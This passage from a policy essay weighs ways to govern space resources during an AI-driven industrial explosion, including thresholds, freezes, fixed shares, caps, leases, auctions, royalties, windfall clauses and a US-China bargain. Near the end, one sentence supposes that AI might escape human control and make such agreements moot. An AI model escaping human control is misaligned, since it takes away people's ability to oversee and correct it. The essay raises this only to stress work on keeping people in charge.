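The terms favoured the United States. Votes depended on expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1%, and its share could never fall below 50.5% as new members joined. An American company, Comsat, ran the network. Important decisions needed another 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share. Canada, Japan and Australia together held only 8.5%, so the United States also needed some European support. For some of those decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock, so the votes of those three countries were then enough.

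European governments had thought about threatening to build a rival system, but they didn't have the technology. The promise of a new negotiation made the American terms easier to accept, because everyone expected the American lead to shrink, which would let Europe bargain harder later. The Americans cared most about early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use, and were willing to give up some later influence in return for speed.

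Talks on permanent terms began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% regardless of use, moved management from Comsat to Intelsat by 1979, and made it easier for members to set up regional systems.

This worked because the weaker side expected to get stronger. In an industrial explosion, it might expect to fall further behind. In Davidson's example of accelerating growth, the leader's share of output rises from 60% to 75% in five years, so a follower that signed a five-year deal would be in a worse position when it ended. The Intelsat study similarly notes that, with AI, the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects its dominance to grow.

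If a cap on extraction lapses unless everyone renews it, the leader can end it by refusing to negotiate. It would be safer to let permissions expire but keep limits in force until governments replace them, as in Antarctica. Governments could still review the limits every few years, which would address much of MacAskill's concern about locking in rules that people may later regret.

### One trigger, step by step

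Suppose governments agree now that a limit on space industry will start when the space economy reaches 1% of Earth's. They would first have to decide what to count. The space economy is already about 0.6% of Earth's. If growth in satellite services doubled it in a year while the rest of the economy did not grow, it would pass 1% in about nine months, even with no mining in space.

Counting only what people extract or make in space would solve that problem, but a percentage could still have the opposite problem of never rising. If industry on Earth and in space both doubled every year, the space share would stay the same, however much of the asteroid belt had been used. Money is also a poor measure, because a factory that turns asteroids into more factories may not sell anything.

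A fixed physical quantity would be better, such as the power that equipment in space generates. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, so a 1% threshold would be 200 gigawatts. Near the Earth, solar panels that convert 30% of sunlight into electricity would need an area of about 490 square kilometres to produce that much. Other countries could probably see them. SpaceX's million satellites alone would reach the threshold if each generated 200 kilowatts, so governments would have to decide whether orbital data centres count.

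Someone also has to measure how close activity is to a limit. The Outer Space Treaty's reporting duty is too weak for this, and a government whose companies are near a limit has an incentive to undercount. An international body could check the reports using telescopes and inspection rights like those in the Antarctic Treaty. It would have to work quickly, because year-old figures would be only half the current total.

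| Time, if capacity doubles every year | Power generated in space |
|---|---|
| 6 years before the threshold | 3 gigawatts |
| 3 years before | 25 gigawatts |
| 1 year before | 100 gigawatts |
| At the threshold | 200 gigawatts |
| 1 year after | 400 gigawatts |
| 6 years after | 12,800 gigawatts |

COPUOS will have spent about six years on non-binding principles. If governments started talking only at the 200-gigawatt threshold and took six years, space industry would by then generate 64% as much power as humanity uses today. To finish by the threshold, they would have to start at about 3 gigawatts, the output of three large nuclear reactors, when many of them might think the subject too minor to discuss. If capacity doubled every month instead of every year, growth from 3 to 200 gigawatts would take only six months.

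The rule would therefore work better in two stages. At 3 gigawatts, inspections and negotiations would begin. At 200 gigawatts, nobody could add capacity until there was an agreement. The halt would have to be automatic, since the leader could block or delay a vote. But countries that were behind could then drag out the talks to hold the leader back. Giving each country its own limit would reduce this problem, as followers could keep growing towards theirs, but governments would then have to agree on the size of each limit.

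Other countries would still have to enforce even a well-designed trigger. By the time it applied, the leader would have the largest industry in space, so they would have to rely mainly on pressure applied on Earth, such as cutting off trade or parts. That pressure would work best while the industry still needed supplies from Earth, which is another argument for a low threshold.

### Who gains from waiting

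A freeze could reward cheating, because a country that obeys it would fall behind one that secretly keeps building. MacAskill, writing about slowing AI and industrial growth generally, replies that rivals would probably find out and could then speed up too. Cooperation is much easier when each side can respond to what the other does. He also thinks leaders who are already on top would rather not gamble on a new world order, so they may want a slowdown as long as others accept it too.

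This is convincing if cheating is detected quickly compared with the time capacity takes to double. A cheat whose capacity doubles every year grows by about 19% in three undetected months. If capacity doubles every month, it grows eightfold in that time, and the other side may never catch up. Launches are easy to see, but a factory that reproduces itself inside an asteroid would be harder to spot.

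A freeze in space could also benefit a country that is already ahead, because that country could keep growing on Earth. Whether delay helps the follower depends on how the gap changes in the meantime. If capacity doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead gets 80% of the resources. If the follower copies enough technology during the freeze to cut the lead to one year, the leader's share falls to 67%, but if the lead grows to three years, the leader's share rises to 89%. A freeze therefore helps followers mainly if technology spreads during it, which Davidson thinks would usually happen unless the leader made a determined effort to prevent it.

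### What it would cost investors

A dormant limit would create some of the uncertainty that critics of the Moon Agreement feared, but the cost to an ordinary mine should be small. An investor who wants a 15% annual return values a dollar of profit ten years from now at about 25 cents today, so a rule that might apply in a decade has little effect on the decision to invest. Research, prospecting and small mines could continue below the threshold.

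The objection is much stronger for a company that expects explosive growth. If its profits double every year, most of its value lies in the later years, which the limit would affect. Some of the lost investment would be the kind the limit is meant to discourage, but some might have paid for useful things, such as cheap power. Governments could reduce the damage by fixing the threshold in advance and promising not to confiscate anything built below it.

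Delaying large claims sacrifices very little over the very long term. 80,000 Hours notes that the Earth should stay habitable for up to about a billion years, and that stars will be able to support life for at least tens of thousands of times longer. A 20-year freeze is tiny by comparison, though it would seem long to people who could have used the resources during it.

### Will rules from before advanced AI last?

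Another objection is that this work will be wasted. Moorhouse (2022), in *Space governance*, raises the possibility that developments in AI will supersede early efforts to govern space. A country with far better AI than its rivals might ignore a treaty from the 2020s. More optimistically, governments with good AI advisers might be able to write much better rules in weeks.

Old rules can last surprisingly long, however. Congress meant its 1980 seabed law to be temporary, but companies are applying for permits under it 46 years later. 80,000 Hours points to the American constitution, which has survived while the country's population grew more than a hundredfold. MacAskill hopes public discussion now will set the defaults from which countries later negotiate.

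These examples show that old rules can survive growth, but not that they can restrain a country that has outgrown everyone else. The seabed law has lasted partly because it suits the United States. A limit agreed today would be most likely to hold if it applied early, while several countries could still enforce it, and if breaking it were obvious. It would be much less useful against an actor already too powerful to stop.

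### Deudney's case for staying close to Earth

MacAskill's main reason for waiting is to make better decisions about how to use space. The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks expansion itself is the danger. Milligan's *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?* (2024) reviews the argument of Deudney's book *Dark Skies* (2020), which calls ambitious expansion "deeply undesirable" for at least several centuries.

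Deudney has four main worries. Weapons in space could make nuclear war on Earth more likely. Building and running infrastructure in space could push the world towards a single authoritarian government. Anyone who can steer asteroids away from Earth can also steer them towards it. A colony on Mars might eventually fight a war with Earth that could destroy civilisation.

Deudney would keep satellites that monitor the Earth and help verify disarmament, along with modest science missions, but give up most of the rest. He would not let any single government or company be able to redirect asteroids. This is much stricter than MacAskill's threshold of 200 gigawatts. A single space tug would use a negligible share of that power, yet an asteroid the size of Bennu would hit the Earth with the energy of roughly 1,200 megatons of TNT, about 24 times that of the largest nuclear test. A limit on the total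 size of space industry therefore would not address Deudney's third worry, which needs a rule about particular machines.

Milligan accepts that the risks are real but isn't persuaded that expansion must end badly. The technology for throwing an asteroid could also deflect one, so the danger might be greatest for a limited period. He doubts anyone can predict the overall direction of such a complicated process. He also sees no realistic way to get countries to give up their ambitions, just as they never gave up nuclear weapons. That is a good objection to relying on restraint, but it doesn't show that restraint would be undesirable if countries could agree on it.

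Milligan's main argument for going further is scientific. Research on Venus helped people recognise the greenhouse effect on Earth, and he thinks studying other planets could help again as the climate changes. He expects this research to be weaker without the larger infrastructure that expansion brings.

Other supporters of expansion want settlements for their own sake. According to 80,000 Hours, a self-sustaining settlement could help humanity recover from a disaster on Earth, and more resources could allow growth to continue for centuries longer, perhaps with less conflict. However, it says such settlements are a long way off. The air on Mars is about 1% as dense as Earth's, the soil is toxic, and a base would at first need constant supplies.

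A backup settlement wouldn't need a large share of the solar system. A million settlers using 100 kilowatts each, around ten times what the average American uses, would need 100 gigawatts, half the threshold. So the case for settling early is a strong argument against Deudney's restraint but a weak one against a limit on very large claims.

MacAskill thinks the world probably won't choose to delay. 80,000 Hours also doubts that enough countries would agree to a serious delay, given the money and military advantages at stake. It thinks settling in advance how to allocate property in space is more promising.

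## Dividing claims in advance: shares, caps, leases and auctions

Governments could agree now on who gets what, instead of putting off large claims. Expansion could then go ahead, but every country would have to give up its chance of taking everything. That should be easier to accept while nobody knows who would win.

### Bargaining before anyone knows who will lead

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources after superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to a 20% chance of getting all of them. Countries have to agree on shares before anyone wins, because the winner has little reason to share.

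Suppose the available resources are a billion times the Earth's, which is roughly right for sunlight, and a loser keeps one unit, equal to the Earth's own resources. Suppose also that a country values resources by their base-10 logarithm, so each tenfold increase is worth the same to it.

certain share: log₁₀(0.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 8.3

gamble: 0.2 × log₁₀(10⁹) + 0.8 × log₁₀(1) = 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.8

The certain share is far better than the gamble, which is worth only as much as a guaranteed 63 units. A rival with the remaining 80% chance of winning would also gain from the deal, since a certain 80% share scores 8.9 and its gamble scores 7.2.

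This result depends heavily on valuing resources logarithmically. If value instead rises in proportion to resources, the certain share is worth 200 million units, and the gamble is worth the same to within one unit. Someone who wants to create as many happy lives as possible, or to spread a religion as far as they can, might value resources this way. They would refuse any certain share smaller than their chance of winning. An actor that wants to dominate everyone else would prefer the gamble, because a 20% share wouldn't let it dominate anybody. Early agreement therefore appeals most to governments that mainly want their own people to be safe and rich, and least to the actors that others have most reason to fear.

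Even an actor that values resources in proportion to their quantity might sign an agreement to divide them if racing were dangerous. A 10% chance of a war that left both sides with nothing would reduce the expected value of racing to 180 million units.

The range of acceptable deals narrows as it becomes clearer who would win. The table shows the smallest guaranteed share a country would accept in place of its gamble, again calculated using the logarithm.

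| Country's chance of taking everything | Smallest share it would accept |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% |
| 80% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 13% |
| 99% | 81% |
| 99.9% | 98% |
| 100% | 100% |

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works through a smaller case, in which the United States and China have equal chances of winning 10,000 units. Each side values that gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each 5,000. The stronger side would prefer the gamble to an even split only if its chance of winning were above about 92%.

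Governments may also disagree about their odds of winning. If each thinks it has a 70% chance and values resources in proportion to their amount, each will demand at least 70% of the resources, so no deal is possible. If value instead grows with the logarithm of resources, each would still accept any share above 0.2%. The odds are hard to estimate now because the United States dominates launches and China has more factories.

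### Fixed shares for countries or people

The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, has proposed dividing the Moon's surface among the world's countries. According to The Hill's *Is it time to sell the moon?*, each country would rent, sell or give plots to its citizens, and companies would pay them to use the land. The plan would need a new treaty, because the Outer Space Treaty forbids national appropriation.

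If governments divided the Moon's surface by population, each person would get about 4,600 square metres, or roughly two-thirds of a football pitch. Nearly all the plots would be ordinary dusty plain, but a few would be on the sunlit ridges at the poles. Governments could avoid this inequality by giving each country a percentage of the income from the whole Moon, or by pairing sites, as the seabed's parallel system does.

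Equal shares could also waste resources. 80,000 Hours warns that a duty to share everything would leave little incentive to reach anything. That is a good argument against sharing all the proceeds, but not against sharing a fifth of them. Unused shares are a separate problem, mainly for sunlight, because sunlight that nobody collects is lost for good. A country that can't use its share of sunlight should be able to rent it out.

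*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios, recommends how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040. Its supplement on space suggests another way to divide claims, which is to give them to people, who could then trade them. A critic's essay, *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, reports that the supplement also considers a waiting period before anyone can sell, and a staged release of the resources, with 10% released now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on.

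The waiting period is meant to protect people who may sell too cheaply. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders ended up with the assets. The critic would ban all sales of space claims, as well as thousand-year leases and loans secured by claims. That would prevent a repeat of the Russian sales, but it would leave claims of little use to owners who can't reach their asteroids. Letting owners rent out their claims for a few years at a time would give them an income without the risk of losing everything.

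### Caps on any one holder

A cap limits how much any one country or company can hold and leaves the rest for others, without deciding who they will be. The seabed regime already limits how many sites one state's companies can have. For private deals over future resources, Forethought suggests limiting either how much anyone can own or how much of their claim they can trade away, and gives 10% as an example.

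Caps are simple to administer because nobody has to value sites, hold a sale or pay out money. The obvious way to evade a cap is to claim through new companies or friendly countries, so inspectors would have to add up all the claims under common control.

The effect of a cap also depends on what the percentage refers to. If no country may have more than 20% of current output, a leader at the cap can't grow faster than everyone else, and rivals could hold it back by refusing to grow. A cap of 20% of the resource itself, such as the metal in the asteroid belt, avoids this, but a company that doubled its extraction every year would reach the cap only two years and four months before it would otherwise have taken the whole belt. It could also fill its 20% with the asteroids that are easiest to mine, so those would need a separate cap.

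### Leases, deadlines and homesteads

A lease gives someone exclusive use of a place for a limited time. Beldavs suggests in *Equitable sharing of benefits of space resources* that an international regime could grant companies industrial rights over a defined territory. The Hague group's priority rights would work similarly.

A lease, like a freeze, suits a sunlit ridge better than a deposit of ice. Even on a ridge, an expiring lease helps only if someone else can take over the site. If the leader is the only possible tenant after ten years, it will probably renew the lease on easy terms. A use-or-lose deadline like the ITU's would also favour the leader.

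Some proposals go further and give ownership to whoever uses the land first. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Homesteading the Final Frontier* supports a US law that would recognise land claims on other worlds if the claimant met certain conditions. Owners could sell their titles or borrow against them, which would help pay for development. But the law would reward speed more than any other arrangement discussed here, and recognising land titles on the Moon would be hard to reconcile with the ban on appropriation.

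### Auctions, and whether they favour the rich

An auction gives a site to the highest bidder, so the fastest company doesn't automatically get it. A 2004 article in The Space Review argued for auctioning lunar property because races waste resources, and proposed using the money to subsidise settlement. *My Wild Scheme* (2013), a blog post, proposes auctioning the ice in the dark polar craters by the patch and spending the proceeds on feeding, caring for and educating young children.

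These are brief sketches, but governments have made similar ideas work for radio frequencies. Forethought recounts that people treated the first serious proposal to auction frequencies as a joke. The first auction in the United States raised more than $600 million, and later ones raised tens of billions.

The usual objection to auctions is that a bidder with twice the money can buy twice as much. *Dos Capital*, an essay about the far future, lists the assumptions under which today's investors end up owning galaxies, including that governments never do much redistribution. An auction that shared its revenue would redistribute wealth, because the rich would have to pay everyone else for what they took, which they wouldn't have to do in a race to claim resources.

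That reply depends on the price being high, which is doubtful if only one company can reach the site. With no rival bidders, that company could buy an asteroid for almost nothing. A minimum price would help, and so would selling only a small part of the resource each year, so that later arrivals could bid too. Regulators who auction radio frequencies often limit how much one bidder can buy, and a space auction would need such a limit even more.

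### Royalties and a tax on the Moon

Governments could also let companies take what they like and charge them for it. Tax Notes (2021) published a plan for a Moon tax, set by international agreement, that could help pay for protection against pandemics. According to Boston University's *A Moon Tax*, if companies occupied 2.5% of the surface and paid $20,000 a year for each unit of land, an international body would have $18 billion a year to share out.

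These figures imply that a unit is about one square kilometre. A company that covered the 200-by-500-metre sunlit area near the south pole would therefore pay only $2,000 a year, so the tax would be a poor way to charge for the best sites. It would also raise little in total, about $2.20 for each person on Earth.

A royalty on what a company extracts would match the value better. During an industrial explosion, though, the leader might have no sales to charge a percentage of. The leader could pay in machines instead. Suppose it starts with the whole space industry, capacity doubles every year, and it hands over 10% of each year's new machines to other countries, whose machines also double every year:

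leader's share after *n* years = (1.9 ÷ 2)ⁿ = 0.95ⁿ

After ten years the leader would have 60% and the others 40%. A fairly small royalty can therefore have a large effect if the recipients reinvest it, whereas $2.20 a head would just get spent. The arrangement is weak if the leader can switch off the machines remotely or refuse to supply parts, because the other countries then don't really control their 40%.

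Governments may keep the payment for themselves, whatever form it takes. Oil has made the ruling family of Equatorial Guinea very rich while much of the population has stayed poor. Alaska, however, has sent nearly every resident a yearly payment from its oil fund since 1982. An international body could also pay people directly, but it would need governments to let it identify and reach them. The governments least likely to share the money are also the least likely to cooperate.

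### Promises to share windfall profits

AI companies could commit to sharing their profits without waiting for governments. In 2020 researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a Windfall Clause, a commitment to give away part of any extremely large future profits. On one of their illustrative scales, a company would give 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of those above 10%. A company with profits of 2% of world output, more than $2 trillion a year, would give away about a tenth of them. 80,000 Hours suggests that similar rules for very large windfalls could be useful in space.

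Such a promise costs a company very little at first, and much more as the windfall gets closer. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and said the rest would go to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the caps when it restructured in 2025, and the nonprofit took a stake of about 26% instead. That stake could be worth a great deal, but OpenAI renegotiated its promise before it had to pay anything.

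A windfall promise also has the same weakness as a royalty, since a company that reinvests everything may have little profit to share. The promise covers only profits, so even a company that paid in full would keep its asteroids.

### What lagging states can withhold

All of these arrangements need enforcement. *Four Alternative Scenarios of Commons in Space* (Yap, Janssen and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of international treaties which found that enforcement was one of the few things that made them succeed. Most treaties have no credible enforcement.

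Computer chips are probably other countries' strongest source of leverage. Essential parts of the supply chain are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Forethought expects this to give them substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, because chip factories and the machines inside them take a long time to build. A leader that wants to double its computing power in a year needs as many new chips as it already has, so an embargo would affect it within months.

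The power wouldn't last forever. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that Washington can't indefinitely stop China from acquiring more computing power, and allies presumably couldn't hold back Washington indefinitely either. Once robots can build chip factories quickly, an embargo may delay its target by only a year or two.

Launch sites give other countries much less leverage, because the United States and China both have their own. Rivals could try to disrupt launches instead. Parrack and Davidson's podcast, as summarised in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), covers jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. A strike on a launch site in Florida or Hainan would be an act of war, so most countries could not credibly threaten one.

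Countries could also refuse to buy from the leader. This would hurt a company that sells platinum or broadband, but not one whose factories mainly supply each other. Refusing to buy is therefore most effective early on, while a space industry still needs revenue from customers on Earth.

Other countries can refuse to recognise the leader's title indefinitely without giving anything up. Their refusal makes it harder for the leader to borrow and get insurance, which matters to a start-up but hardly at all to a superpower with its own robots. It may still matter later, because a follower that catches up will feel freer to enter a site if it never recognised the leader's title there. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a related point about clear rules: if a grab plainly breaks international law, other countries are more likely to step in while they still can.

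### Can a leader bind itself?

A leader could promise to stop at its share, but the others would need a reason to believe that promise once the leader no longer needed them. Forethought suggests that two powers could grow in proportion, so that neither could win through a single breach and each could punish small ones. Each would need to see what the other was building. Washington and Moscow used satellites and inspections to verify their nuclear arms treaties, but a decisive new technology might be easier to hide than a missile.

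AI could make promises more binding. Each side could give enforcement to AI systems it couldn't overrule, or the two sides could build a joint force under AI control. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) applies the idea to other stars, where every probe would carry an AI that stopped colonists from seizing others' resources. A flaw shared by all these AIs could be disastrous, and Forethought would probably oppose using them without strong guarantees that they would enforce only a few narrow rules.

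No government has tested anything like this, and better monitoring wouldn't be enough. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification does nothing to solve the problem of commitment. A country may know that its rival is cheating and have no way to make it stop.

The leader would be more convincing if it gave something up at the start. For example, it could put chip factories under joint ownership in several countries, or begin handing over machines while it still depends on others for parts. Taking back the factories or machines would be a visible act of aggression, whereas breaking a promise about the asteroid belt might only mean carrying on as before.

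*On Owning Galaxies* raises the more basic possibility that property rights won't survive advanced AI at all. If AI escapes human control, agreements between governments about asteroids will hardly matter. Dividing claims is worthwhile only if people stay in charge, so it can't replace work on keeping them in charge.

### A bargain between the United States and China

A deal between the United States and China would cover most of the relevant capacity and need only two countries to agree. Each could promise that, if it pulled ahead, it would respect the other's sovereignty and leave it an agreed share of space resources. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI proposes a similar deal for AI, in which the two countries would set up a joint laboratory and split the computing power for running its models roughly equally. That split would also make it harder for either country to direct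 a much larger automated industry than the other.

The Chinese and American governments start far apart. Freeman (2025) found that China used to reject the term "global commons" but now applies it to outer space, while the United States has rejected it for space since 2020. The 2011 American law against working with China is a smaller obstacle because it restricts NASA's spending and wouldn't stop diplomats from negotiating. The Space Review suggests that the two countries could begin by sharing scientific information. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote *AI 2040*, calls its plan for cooperation a proposal, not a prediction.

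Spain and Portugal set a discouraging precedent for two powers dividing a world they haven't explored. Within 15 months of Columbus's return from his first voyage in March 1493, they had agreed on a line that split the Americas between them. *Carving up the future* points out that the two countries had no maps of the land and weren't sure it was a new continent. They didn't consult the people who lived there, and England, France and the Netherlands later ignored the line.

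An American-Chinese deal that left out everyone else would have the same faults, and would resemble the future that Yap and colleagues call a "Space Cartel". But the two powers would lose little by leaving room for others. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, taking 30% each instead of 50% would lower each power's score only from 8.7 to 8.5, and would leave 40% for the rest of the world.

### Restraint by the United States alone

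The United States could also limit itself without waiting for China. Forethought suggests that the United States could set precedents for how countries use space, and gives the example of a pledge to cap the new power generation it builds each year, in the hope that China would do the same. For space, Congress could amend its 2015 law so that no American company could own more than a set amount of what it mined, or more than a set share of any one resource. Because SpaceX dominates the launch market, an American law alone would cover most of what people send into space.

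Congress might have its own reasons to limit claims. A company that held most of the asteroid belt could become more powerful than the government that licensed it. A credible limit would also give China less reason to race or to threaten American launch sites.

The risk is that China ignores the limit. The United States could therefore make the limit conditional, so that it lapsed if another country exceeded the same amount. The country would give up very little by adopting a conditional limit today, since no company is close to mining that much. But current policy, set out in the November proclamation, doesn't limit how much Americans can take. Congress could also repeal its own cap at any time, and American companies would lobby hardest for repeal when they were about to reach the cap.
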